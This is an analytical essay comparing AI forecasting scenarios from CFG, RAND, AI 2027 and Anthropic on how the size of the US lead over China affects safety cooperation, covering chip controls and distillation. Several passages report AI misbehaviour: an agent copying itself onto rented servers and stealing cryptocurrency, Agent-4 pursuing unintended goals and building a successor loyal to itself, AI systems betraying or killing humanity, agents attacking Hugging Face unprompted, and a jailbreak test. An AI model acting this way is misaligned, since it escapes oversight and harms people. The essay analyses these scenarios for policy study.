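Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) began by listing 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. They cut the list to nine by removing factors that mainly drive the others or mainly follow from them, then turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question. Two of the questions are whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, and whether developers have a reliable way to align systems too capable for people to supervise.

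Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. CFG removed combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and it describes four exclusions. Applied exactly as written, they leave

5 × 3 × 7 × 2 = 210.

CFG's rules permit five of the eight combinations of answers to the questions about automated research, alignment and US–China rivalry. They permit three of the four combinations for open-weight models and safeguards, and seven of the eight for a clear front-runner, the American lead and an international agreement. CFG placed no restriction on the last question, whether AI agents are economically useful, so both answers remain. Multiplying these numbers gives 210 combinations. The researchers used their judgement to group these into about ten narratives, which they eventually grouped into five scenarios with two endings each.

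Geopolitics enters mainly through three of the nine questions:

- **A narrow American lead:** is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- **Escalating rivalry:** have both governments launched very large projects to win a decisive strategic advantage through AI?
- **An international agreement:** have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the European Union, agreed to binding limits on the most powerful models?

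CFG is inconsistent about what counts as a "narrow" American lead. It excludes any future with a clear front-runner (one developer at least a year ahead of all others), a narrow American lead and no international agreement. In explaining this exclusion, CFG describes the narrow lead as at least a year. But the exclusion makes sense if narrow means less than a year, since an American company cannot be a year ahead of everyone and also less than a year ahead of China.

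Read literally, though, the rule also removes a future in which a Chinese company is a year ahead and there is no agreement, because the American lead would then be negative and therefore less than a year. CFG may not have intended this, but China doesn't have a clear lead in any of its ten endings. RAND's grid has its problems, but it did require someone to write that scenario.

CFG also excludes every future in which the United States and China race intensely before AI has begun to automate AI research. This is a political judgement, because CFG doubts that governments would treat AI as a top security priority without very rapid gains. Someone who thinks governments also race out of fear or for prestige would have included those futures.

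CFG left the security of AI companies and a Chinese move against Taiwan out of its nine factors because it saw them as causes of other factors. Both are still central to its arms-race scenario.

### The five scenarios

The five scenarios in CFG's *The future of AI* differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several dominate.

| Scenario | The gap between the United States and China | What happens between them |
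|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Matters less, because AI progress stalls | Talk of an arms race fades; in one ending, a wave of cyberattacks leads both to ban powerful open models |
| Big AI | China is more than a year behind by early 2027 | Neither an arms race nor a safety agreement |
| Diplomacy | Both have leading companies; CFG gives no figure | An accident leads to limits on releases, then to a treaty or to renewed competition |
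| Arms Race | China catches up by stealing American models, then falls behind again | The United States rejects a pause; war or a tense truce follows |
| Take-off | Chinese open models are a few months behind, and later both countries have superhuman AI | Both race, and AI systems end up running much of the world |

CFG gives its most detailed account of a US–China deal in Diplomacy. In late 2027 an American AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly by phishing and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. The damage is minor, but the incident alarms the public, and the two presidents set up a hotline. In early 2029 an American company announces that it cannot make its newest model safe and asks both governments to ban models above a certain level of ability.

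Neither government is willing to stop its own research while it suspects the other of running secret projects. Instead, both countries stop their companies from releasing more capable models, ban open-source models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations, and tighten security at data centres. Development inside the companies continues. The two governments agree on what each can check, because a public release is much harder to hide than a training run.

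The two endings depend on whether alignment research succeeds. In one, researchers find a way to detect deception in AI systems. The United States, China, the EU and dozens of other countries then sign a licensing treaty, with audits and on-site inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the other, alignment research falls behind, partly because the agreement's ban on releases, which was meant to make AI safer, keeps outside researchers from studying the best models. The United States eventually allows limited use of a powerful new system in classified data centres, and China does the same within days.

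Verification is also central to Arms Race. China steals the weights of several American models with an insider's help and catches up by June 2027. It then falls behind again because it has weaker infrastructure and lacks know-how that the weights don't contain. In July 2028 China proposes that both countries pause military AI, and it links the offer to its actions in the Taiwan Strait. The United States, which is ahead, refuses, arguing that nobody could check compliance.

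In the first ending, China invades Taiwan, and automated weapons speed up the war that follows. In the second, China blockades Taiwan, both sides come close to nuclear war, and the United States agrees to pause some military programmes if China does the same. Auditors from other countries move into data centres and chip factories. The United States accepts imperfect checks because the alternative has become much worse, not because anything about the lead or the technology has made verification easier. CFG's first draft contained only the war, and the researchers added the truce after outside experts argued that the rivals might act with more restraint.

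The United States has its most comfortable lead over China in the Big AI scenario, but no safety agreement follows. Chinese companies are short of chips, but Beijing does not start an all-out race, because AI agents are not yet decisive in war. Washington's serious dispute is with Europe. In one ending, the US government tries to stop cloud companies worldwide from hosting large training runs for open-weight models. American companies later suspend their services in the EU during a disagreement over regulation, and Europeans have no replacements.

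RAND treats allied cooperation mainly as something the United States needs to stay ahead, whereas CFG, writing from Europe, considers what happens to the allies when the United States leads. The Canadian workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* similarly lists, alongside attacks by rogue actors, the danger that countries will decline economically and militarily because they adopt AI too slowly.

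CFG deliberately gave its scenarios no probabilities. It published charts of training compute and automated research, but it chose the numbers to match the stories. Training compute initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold a year in Take-off. The charts make the scenarios easier to compare, but they are not independent evidence for any of them.

### One story with a branch

RAND and CFG both say they are not making predictions, whereas the stated goal of *AI 2027* is predictive accuracy. Kokotajlo writes there that he and his co-authors drafted the story, scrapped it and started again many times until they had a version they found plausible. They drew on background research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends. They first wrote the ending in which the race continues, then a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises.

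*AI 2027* follows an invented American company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind at the start. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, hoping to beat both its American rivals and DeepCent, China's leading company. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, and by autumn DeepCent is about two months behind. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, has goals they did not intend. A committee of company executives and government officials must choose between continuing to use it and slowing down, which could end the United States' lead.

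If the committee continues, Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The United States and China later make peace on terms proposed by their AI systems, and agree to replace those systems with one that both helped to design. The new system serves neither country and kills humanity. If the committee slows down, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer models, using computing power taken over from its American competitors to stay ahead. The two countries also make a deal in this ending, but the American AI is loyal and the Chinese AI secretly betrays its government in the negotiations.

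Both endings contain a US–China agreement, but the outcome depends on whether each government can trust the AI that negotiates and enforces the deal on its behalf. That problem hardly figures in RAND's Corked Bottle, where the governments themselves do the cheating. Rodriguez and Cox sum up the outcomes as human extinction in the faster ending and an irreversible concentration of power in the slower one.

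Because the story has dates and numbers, its authors can check it against events. In early 2026 AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The committee's decision comes in October 2027, 30 months after publication. If everything kept to 65 percent of the original pace, it would take

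30 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 46 months,

and the decision would move to early 2029. That is only a rough guide, since the grading covers 2025 and the pace may have changed since then. It also says little about the geopolitics. The theft, the committee's choice and the deals with China all belong to 2027 or later, so a good score for 2025 would not have made them any more credible.

AI Futures Project has also changed some of its assumptions to see what follows. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals only one month behind, because several American companies were competing for the lead by the start of 2026. With rivals that close, a company that withdraws a dangerous model may lose its place to an American competitor long before China catches up, and an agreement with Beijing would not prevent that.

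### Starting from a policy

A writer can also start with a policy and work out what conditions it would need to succeed. The *AI 2027* team did this in 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified deal in which the United States and China ban runaway improvement of AI by AI. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, after years of work on alignment and on spreading the technology's power more widely.

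According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would let companies in several countries keep advancing slowly while disclosing everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check what they were doing. Lawfare reports that the team calls its method "scenario scrutiny", which means writing out a policy in detail to see where it might fail. This can reveal missing steps, such as who inspects what. It can't show that Washington and Beijing would sign, because it assumes they do.

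*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also sorts futures by strategy, into four paths. Under a light-touch approach, governments leave development mostly to private companies. In a national project, the US government races to build superintelligence first and then tries to stop others from building it. Under threatened sabotage, countries hold each other back by being ready to attack any project that gets too far ahead. The last path, which the institute favours, is to build an "off switch" (the legal and technical means to stop dangerous development everywhere) and then agree on a halt.

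Who leads matters differently on each path. The national project fails if the American lead is too short. Sabotage works only if each country can see and damage what the other is building, and a country that is well behind may still be able to do both. A halt depends much more on verification than on the size of the lead.

### What each method can show

RAND's grid is good at making people consider futures they would rather ignore, because an empty cell is obvious and somebody has to fill it, even if the only available story is weak. But each scenario mostly describes an end state, with little detail about the order of events leading to it. This is a serious gap for a government that wants to know when to propose talks.

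CFG's approach lets readers find the exact point at which a scenario was excluded, which is how they can see that a Chinese lead is missing. Its weakness is that every question must be answered yes or no. A lead of two weeks and a lead of eleven months both count as narrow, as does every lag of three to eight months found in the broader tests of 2026. If cooperation becomes easier or harder somewhere between two weeks and eleven months, CFG's questions can't capture it.

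A single story handles timing best. In *AI 2027* the theft comes months before the discovery about Agent-4, so DeepCent has had time to use what China stole, and the committee has only two months to spare. Detail has a cost, however. Suppose that a story depends on five events, and that each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

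Each event in a scenario may look likely, yet the whole story will probably not come true. Vivid detail tends to make a story more believable even though it makes the story less probable. This caution applies more to *AI 2027* than to RAND's short sketches.

In The Corked Bottle and Diplomacy, the United States and China agree to limits after an accident, and in one ending of Arms Race they do so after a near-war. This pattern is limited evidence that cooperation needs a shock, because the scenario sets are not independent. Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland advised CFG on its scenarios, and CFG used *AI 2027*'s projections to help set its upper limits for compute. Jeff Alstott of RAND was also in CFG's expert group, and Pavel and colleagues thank him for supporting their report. The same plot may recur because it is plausible or because people in this small field have read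 one another's work.

None of these methods isolates the effect of a lead on cooperation, which would require changing only the size of the lead. RAND's "The New '90s" and "Mushroom Cloud Computing" have similar leads but different reactions from China. In *AI 2027*, the two-month lead is the same in both endings, but the committee's decision differs. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 come closer to isolating the effect, because the size of the American lead distinguishes them.

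## Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published *2028* on 14 May 2026, while President Trump was visiting China, as ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026) noted. The paper ties the size of the American lead to safety cooperation more directly than RAND or CFG does, and it recommends policies to bring about one of its two futures. Anthropic expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028. It argues that US policy in 2026 will decide whether China gets such AI at almost the same time as the US or one to two years later.

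### The two futures

Anthropic lists four fronts but does not develop political stability, which it calls resilience. The two scenarios therefore differ on the other three fronts and in their consequences.

| | The United States far ahead | China close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | US models lead by 12 to 24 months, and the lead is growing | Chinese models are a few months behind |
| Domestic adoption | AI transforms American finance, healthcare and science | China puts slightly weaker models to better use in its economy and armed forces |
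| Global distribution | Chinese companies sell AI only to a small group of autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centres run cheap Chinese models, above all in poorer countries |
| Cyber security | Defenders in democracies close off Chinese access to their networks | Chinese military hackers reach infrastructure in most countries |
| Safety cooperation | Washington has leverage to win Beijing's cooperation | Anthropic describes none |

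In the first scenario, an American company releases a model in 2028 that China cannot match until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic says this lead would give democracies time to set the rules. In the second, China can export its own older chips because it meets demand at home with American chips that it buys under licence, smuggles in or rents abroad.

In the first scenario, the United States has a longer lead, more allies, more customers and safer networks than in the second. If Beijing cooperated in the first, any of these differences might be the reason.

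The second scenario also resembles the present, since the broader tests of 2026 found Chinese models roughly a few months behind. Readers can therefore use current events to check some of what Anthropic expects from a close race. The paper's introduction describes a more alarming version in which China catches up with the United States and even overtakes it. Anthropic treats both versions as one scenario, although a narrow American lead and a Chinese lead would give the two governments quite different reasons to talk.

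### From chip controls to safety talks

Anthropic's argument for cooperation begins with export controls and ends with talks. Anthropic never lays out the steps in order, but readers can reconstruct them.

| Step | What Anthropic offers in support | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter controls on chips and distillation slow Chinese laboratories | Production figures, a smuggling case, remarks by Chinese executives | Well |
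| The American lead grows to 12–24 months | No calculation | The low end fits an outside estimate |
| Companies feel less pressure to release early, and governments less fear of regulating | A plausible mechanism | Asserted |
| Washington gains leverage over Beijing | A description of the first future | Asserted |
| Engagement on safety becomes more likely | A general statement | Asserted |

The evidence that the controls have an effect is fairly good. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced chips to China. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the impact of restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic accepts remarks like this but dismisses claims by Chinese officials and state media that the controls are futile, because it thinks they probably hope to influence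 Washington. That may be right, but an executive who wants to buy chips also has a reason to stress how badly he needs them.

Anthropic therefore asks for larger enforcement budgets, limits on renting chips abroad, tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a law stating that distillation attacks are illegal. (The House of Representatives passed a bill on rented chips in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May.)

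Anthropic does not explain where "12 to 24 months" comes from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the think tank IFP that can be used to check it. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and calculates that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Distillation then shortens that lead by about six and a half months. So if Washington could stop distillation completely, the lead would just reach Anthropic's range.

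The upper end is much harder to reach. Suppose that the lead grows by the same amount each time the compute ratio *r* doubles. Fitted to IFP's figures, the lead in months is

13 × log *r* / log 16.

A 12-month lead then requires about 13 times as much compute, and a 24-month lead about 170 times as much. Anthropic might answer that the advantage will compound once AI does more of the research, but that is a forecast about automated research, and chip controls alone would not achieve it.

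The first of the argument's two parts is that a close race with China discourages careful testing and regulation at home. This makes more sense for governments than for companies. An American laboratory's nearest competitor is usually another American laboratory, and would still be if China fell two years behind. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that the leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A longer US lead would do little to stop them from racing one another, though it would weaken the argument that regulating them hands victory to China.

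In the first scenario, America's advantage attracts allies, the alliance strengthens that advantage, and the United States can use its position to encourage China to cooperate on AI governance and trade. Anthropic gives no historical case in which a technological lead produced such cooperation, and it does not say what the United States would offer in return.

### Safety practice in Chinese laboratories

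Anthropic supports its warning about a close race with figures on Chinese safety practice. It reports that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories published any safety evaluation results, and none published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites a CAISI test of DeepSeek's R1-0528 that used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

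The first figure covers only published safety tests. A laboratory might run tests and keep the results to itself, perhaps for good reason where weapons are concerned. Anthropic does not name the survey in its text, explain how the 13 laboratories were chosen or give a matching figure for American ones. Publication still matters for cooperation, because a rival cannot rely on test results it has not seen.

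The gap between 94 and 8 percent is too large to be noise, but it comes from one Chinese model and one jailbreak. That model, R1-0528, dates from May 2025, and DeepSeek had a newer flagship, V4 Pro, by the time Anthropic published its paper. Anthropic also cites an independent assessment from April 2026, in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to these weapons far more often than American frontier models did. This suggests the problem extends beyond DeepSeek and beyond 2025, though the paper gives no percentage for Kimi.

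Refusal rates also matter less for open-weight models than for closed ones, because users can strip out the safeguards. Even a DeepSeek model that refused every malicious request would not stay safe for long. Its developer could usefully test for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights, and the survey of 13 laboratories is more directly relevant to such testing than the jailbreak test is.

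None of these figures shows that a close race causes weak safeguards. American laboratories were in the same race and refused far more requests. Showing an effect would require comparing the same laboratories when the gap was narrow and when it was wide. Chinese companies might even take more risks if they fell further behind, since they would have more catching up to do. ChinaTalk refers to evidence that they already tend to rush to release their models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months.

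The figures do give the United States a reason to discuss testing methods with Chinese laboratories now, whatever the size of the lead.

### The futures that Anthropic left out

The lead can be large or small, and the countries may or may not cooperate, which gives four combinations. Anthropic describes two of them, a large lead with cooperation and a small lead without it. Other writers describe the remaining two. In RAND's "The New '90s", the United States has a large lead and does not negotiate with China. In "The Corked Bottle", the two countries are nearly equal and sign a treaty.

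Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, raises broader objections in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He thinks it is a big leap to conclude that authoritarian repression will take hold around the world if China keeps pace in AI. He also doubts that the world will divide into American and Chinese AI, since some products already combine the two. For example, Perplexity, an American company, lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

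Anthropic claims that cooperation is *more likely* with a large lead. Supporting that claim requires some comparison of cooperation with and without such a lead, but Anthropic's second scenario leaves out safety talks altogether. A few scenarios in which the opposite happens do not refute the claim, since it is only about likelihood and Anthropic calls its own scenarios hypothetical.

Ding also disputes the timetable. He recalls that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and now the date is 2028. Anthropic expects armed forces to field new abilities within weeks, but Ding found far slower change in his research on more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies. Electricity, for example, transformed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also does not accept that China would adopt AI faster, because its businesses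 use cloud computing at half the American rate.

If Ding is right, the case for controls weakens, because over ten years or more China has time to build its own chip industry and supply chains that later controls cannot reach. The weak point in his argument is that AI might help to reorganise the institutions adopting it, which no earlier technology could do. Ding considers this, citing an OpenAI team of three engineers who had AI write all the code for a product and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up its output. This is a good example of friction, but it is one small team working with an early version of the technology.

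### The author's stake

Critics in both countries have pointed to Anthropic's commercial stake in restricting its Chinese competitors. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University attributed Amodei's position to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese open-source models, according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a September post that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI to everyone openly and cheaply. Zhang (2026) reports in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that the post went viral. Liu also has a commercial stake, since DeepSeek competes by offering open, cheap models.

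American critics make a similar complaint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and asks whether the industry should police itself. Ding doubts that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it pirated books is the right one to complain about distillation. He also thinks so few experts challenged the May paper because many of them now work for Anthropic or hope to.

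IFP's estimate independently supports the claims about chips and distillation. Anthropic's interests matter most for the claims that a longer lead would create leverage and that leverage would lead to cooperation, because readers have to take those largely on trust. They also matter for the recommendation that Washington promote exports of American AI, which would win Anthropic customers. That recommendation bears on safety talks only through the hope that a larger group of allies would set better rules.

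### Whether pressure closes off talks

Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the May paper "inexplicably ill-timed". The Chinese newspaper complained that Anthropic had advised Washington to slow China's AI development when it could have advocated dialogue. Ding likewise thinks tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, because governments may one day want to verify an agreement with mechanisms built into the chips, and controls make that harder to arrange with China. He allows that the controls might still be justified, but says Anthropic should acknowledge the harm to cooperation.

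The language might also do harm. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter by Falcucci to The Straits Times, cites a study which found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public more reluctant to cooperate with them against common threats. He says the study was about public opinion, not leaders, who can negotiate with governments they dislike.

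Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling China to get one that binds both countries. This is probably the best defence of chip controls as a route to cooperation, but it does not fit Anthropic's first future very well. A threat works only if the other side can avoid the penalty by agreeing. In that future the controls stay and the lead keeps growing, so Beijing would gain little by cooperating. Anthropic would have a stronger case if it said which controls Washington should relax, and in return for what.

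### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei changed the emphasis four months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, argues that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He proposes three steps:

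- AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The third step has four levels when it comes to China, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. They range from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, with a speed limit on AI that improves itself in between.

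The essay gives cooperation with China a larger role than the May paper did, but it keeps the policy of restricting China. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that Amodei still wants Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned in response against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times said the essay was full of provisions to contain China. Yet Guo also said that all parties should work together on AI, and KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) noted that Trump and Xi were still expected to discuss AI governance later that month.

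Amodei does not propose to spend the American lead on safety, at least not openly. He writes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing would provide time without sacrificing the lead. Whether both are possible depends on how far China slows down too. If the lead starts at *L* months, American companies delay by *D* months, and Chinese companies slow by *S* months as a result, the remaining lead is

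*L* − *D* + *S*.

If American companies had a seven-month lead and delayed for 12 months, China would have to slow by more than five months for the United States to stay ahead. With an 18-month lead, they could wait a year and still be six months ahead even if China did not slow. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wanted in May is thus almost exactly what the United States would need to take the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted in September without falling behind.

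China may well slow down without signing an agreement, because its laboratories learn so much from American ones. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. If American laboratories held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese ones would lose about six months' worth of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the lead more, though probably not eliminate it. On this view, the United States could slow down by itself, and the case for doing so depends less on an agreement with Beijing.

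The New Indian Express is less convinced that slowing down and restricting China go together. It cites a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe a catastrophe would do more damage, and cutting its chip supply does not change that belief. Yet Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. Although chip controls would not persuade China to stop, they could still slow its sprint and give the leader more time.

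Anthropic has since delayed some of its own work unilaterally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is using the time to improve security and alignment, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that it is moving sensitive models to isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. Amodei put the American lead over China at rarely more than six to 12 months, and six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that.

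But Anthropic is using up only its own lead. Other American companies can carry on, and Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Amodei says that Anthropic has at times given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, points out that Amodei also concedes that a company can set an example on safety from second place. If so, Anthropic does not have to be first to influence how others behave, which fits poorly with the May paper's claim that influence over China depends on a large lead.

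Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help with research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a regulator extend the period. Such a law would put the American lead at risk, because American companies would lose two or three months of the new model's help each time they advanced the frontier, while their Chinese competitors would face no such rule. In September, Trump had already rejected government action to slow AI, arguing that it could let China overtake the United States.

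## The assumptions that decide who leads and for how long

A law that made American companies wait 60 to 90 days would put the United States at a disadvantage only if a lead of that length were worth having and the country could keep it. Most leadership scenarios assume both. They rest on some mixture of five assumptions: compute decides who leads, the leader can keep what it builds, being first brings a lasting advantage, the leader can control its own systems, and each government acts as a unit.

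### Compute decides who leads

Anthropic's first scenario depends on the assumption that China cannot keep advancing without the chips that the United States withholds, because a chip shortage keeps China one to two years behind. RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing" depends on the same assumption. If China could keep advancing without those chips, its leaders would have less reason to fear permanent decline. Pavel and colleagues think many countries would then probably develop AGI, which would avoid the war in RAND's scenario but bring other dangers.

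China can buy American chips under licence, smuggle them, rent them abroad or make its own. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in 2022, then loosened the rules in December 2025, when Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January 2026, including testing in the United States, a 25 percent tariff, and a cap limiting China and Macau to half as many chips as American customers received for use in the United States.

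Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Few of these chips seem to have reached the mainland. Beijing also requires import licences, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

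The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips may be too high. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended in October. If that money had paid for all 600,000, each chip would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price. The figure could still be right if Nvidia booked most of the sales in other quarters or did not book them at all.

Part of China's chip shortage was Beijing's own choice. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused Nvidia's H200 chips even before the company stopped sending them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Beijing seems willing to accept less compute now so that Chinese chipmakers have customers. China's refusal makes it harder to tell how much of its lag comes from American controls.

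Anthropic doubts that Chinese chipmakers will catch up, because they cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits and they struggle to make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities. Anthropic also points out that China's big subsidies began years before the controls and have not solved these problems. But for most of that time, Chinese companies could buy better chips from Nvidia. A protected home market is a newer advantage, and it may help Chinese chipmakers more than the subsidies did.

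Renting chips abroad may have mattered more to Chinese companies than buying them. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send controlled chips to any data centre that gives a company based in China access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), or roughly 750 H200s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Data centres that already provide more have 90 days to get a licence. The US and Chinese rules could now restrict the same chips, since Beijing wants most of the H200s to stay outside the mainland and Washington restricts Chinese companies' use of them there.

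The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. That is about five or six times the value of licensed sales, which at $2.4 billion a quarter come to just under $10 billion a year. The forecast may include sales unrelated to China, and Nvidia expects other customers to buy whatever the rule blocks it from selling. Still, a figure this large suggests that Chinese laboratories had found a way around much of the shortage. This would help explain why the large American advantage in chips has produced a lead of only months.

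The rule exempts the recommender systems that shops and social media companies use to suggest products and videos, but the same chips can train a language model. The rule may also face a legal challenge. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that export rules did not cover computing as a service. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought a new law was necessary. If the rule survives and China's lag does not grow over the next year or two, compute probably matters less than Anthropic believes.

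Smuggling is harder to measure because outsiders see only the cases that come to court. The servers in the Supermicro case were worth $2.5 billion, about as much as Nvidia's licensed sales to China in a quarter. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips.

Better algorithms could make up for missing chips. Suppose that a laboratory's effective compute *E* is its hardware *C* multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms *A*:

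*E* = *C* × *A*.

IFP estimates that American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. If that is right, a Chinese laboratory would need algorithms 16 times as efficient to match them. An improvement that everyone knows about doesn't help it catch up, because it raises algorithmic efficiency for both sides. It can catch up only by keeping its own improvements secret or by learning the American laboratories' secrets. Chinese laboratories have made catching up harder for themselves by publishing so many of their models.

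Anthropic argues that compute also determines who finds the better algorithms, since finding them takes many experiments. This is plausible, but Anthropic gives no measurements, and a laboratory that is short of chips has a stronger reason to look for algorithms that need less compute.

### The leader can keep what it builds

If rivals can copy a new model within weeks, the scenario "The New '90s" turns into "The Wild Frontier". RAND describes three ways AGI could spread: developers publish powerful models, thieves steal the weights, or AGI turns out to be cheaper and easier to build than expected.

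Distillation is the best-documented way that American capabilities leak to Chinese laboratories. Anthropic describes these laboratories opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models. It cites an article in Chinese state-owned media that called the practice a "back door" the laboratories rely on, and a former ByteDance researcher who said that distillation saves them from building their own data pipelines. IFP estimates that distillation halves the American lead.

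Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is more useful for catching up than for overtaking. Once a laboratory has matched the stronger model, it has nothing left to copy and needs its own research and compute to get ahead. Distillation therefore helps explain why Chinese models are only a few months behind, but it does little to increase the likelihood of RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage" scenario, in which China leads.

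Suspending foreign nationals' access to the strongest models, as the United States did with Anthropic's in June 2026, shuts out people who use their real names, including customers in allied countries, but does less to stop someone with a false identity. Chinese laboratories also use American models as ordinary research tools, to write code or find errors, and when they do, their accounts look much like any other programmer's. Anthropic suggests that companies share information about suspicious accounts. It also suggests that chip controls would help, because a laboratory needs a certain amount of compute to distil a model well.

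Stealing the weights would give a rival the whole model at once. *AI 2027* and CFG's Arms Race both depend on such a theft, but Anthropic does not mention one in its account of how China keeps up. This omission is weak evidence that nobody has stolen any weights, since thieves and many victims have good reason to keep quiet. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal AGI from China, so it evidently thinks a leader's secrets are vulnerable. If American spies could do that, Chinese spies could presumably do the same to an American company.

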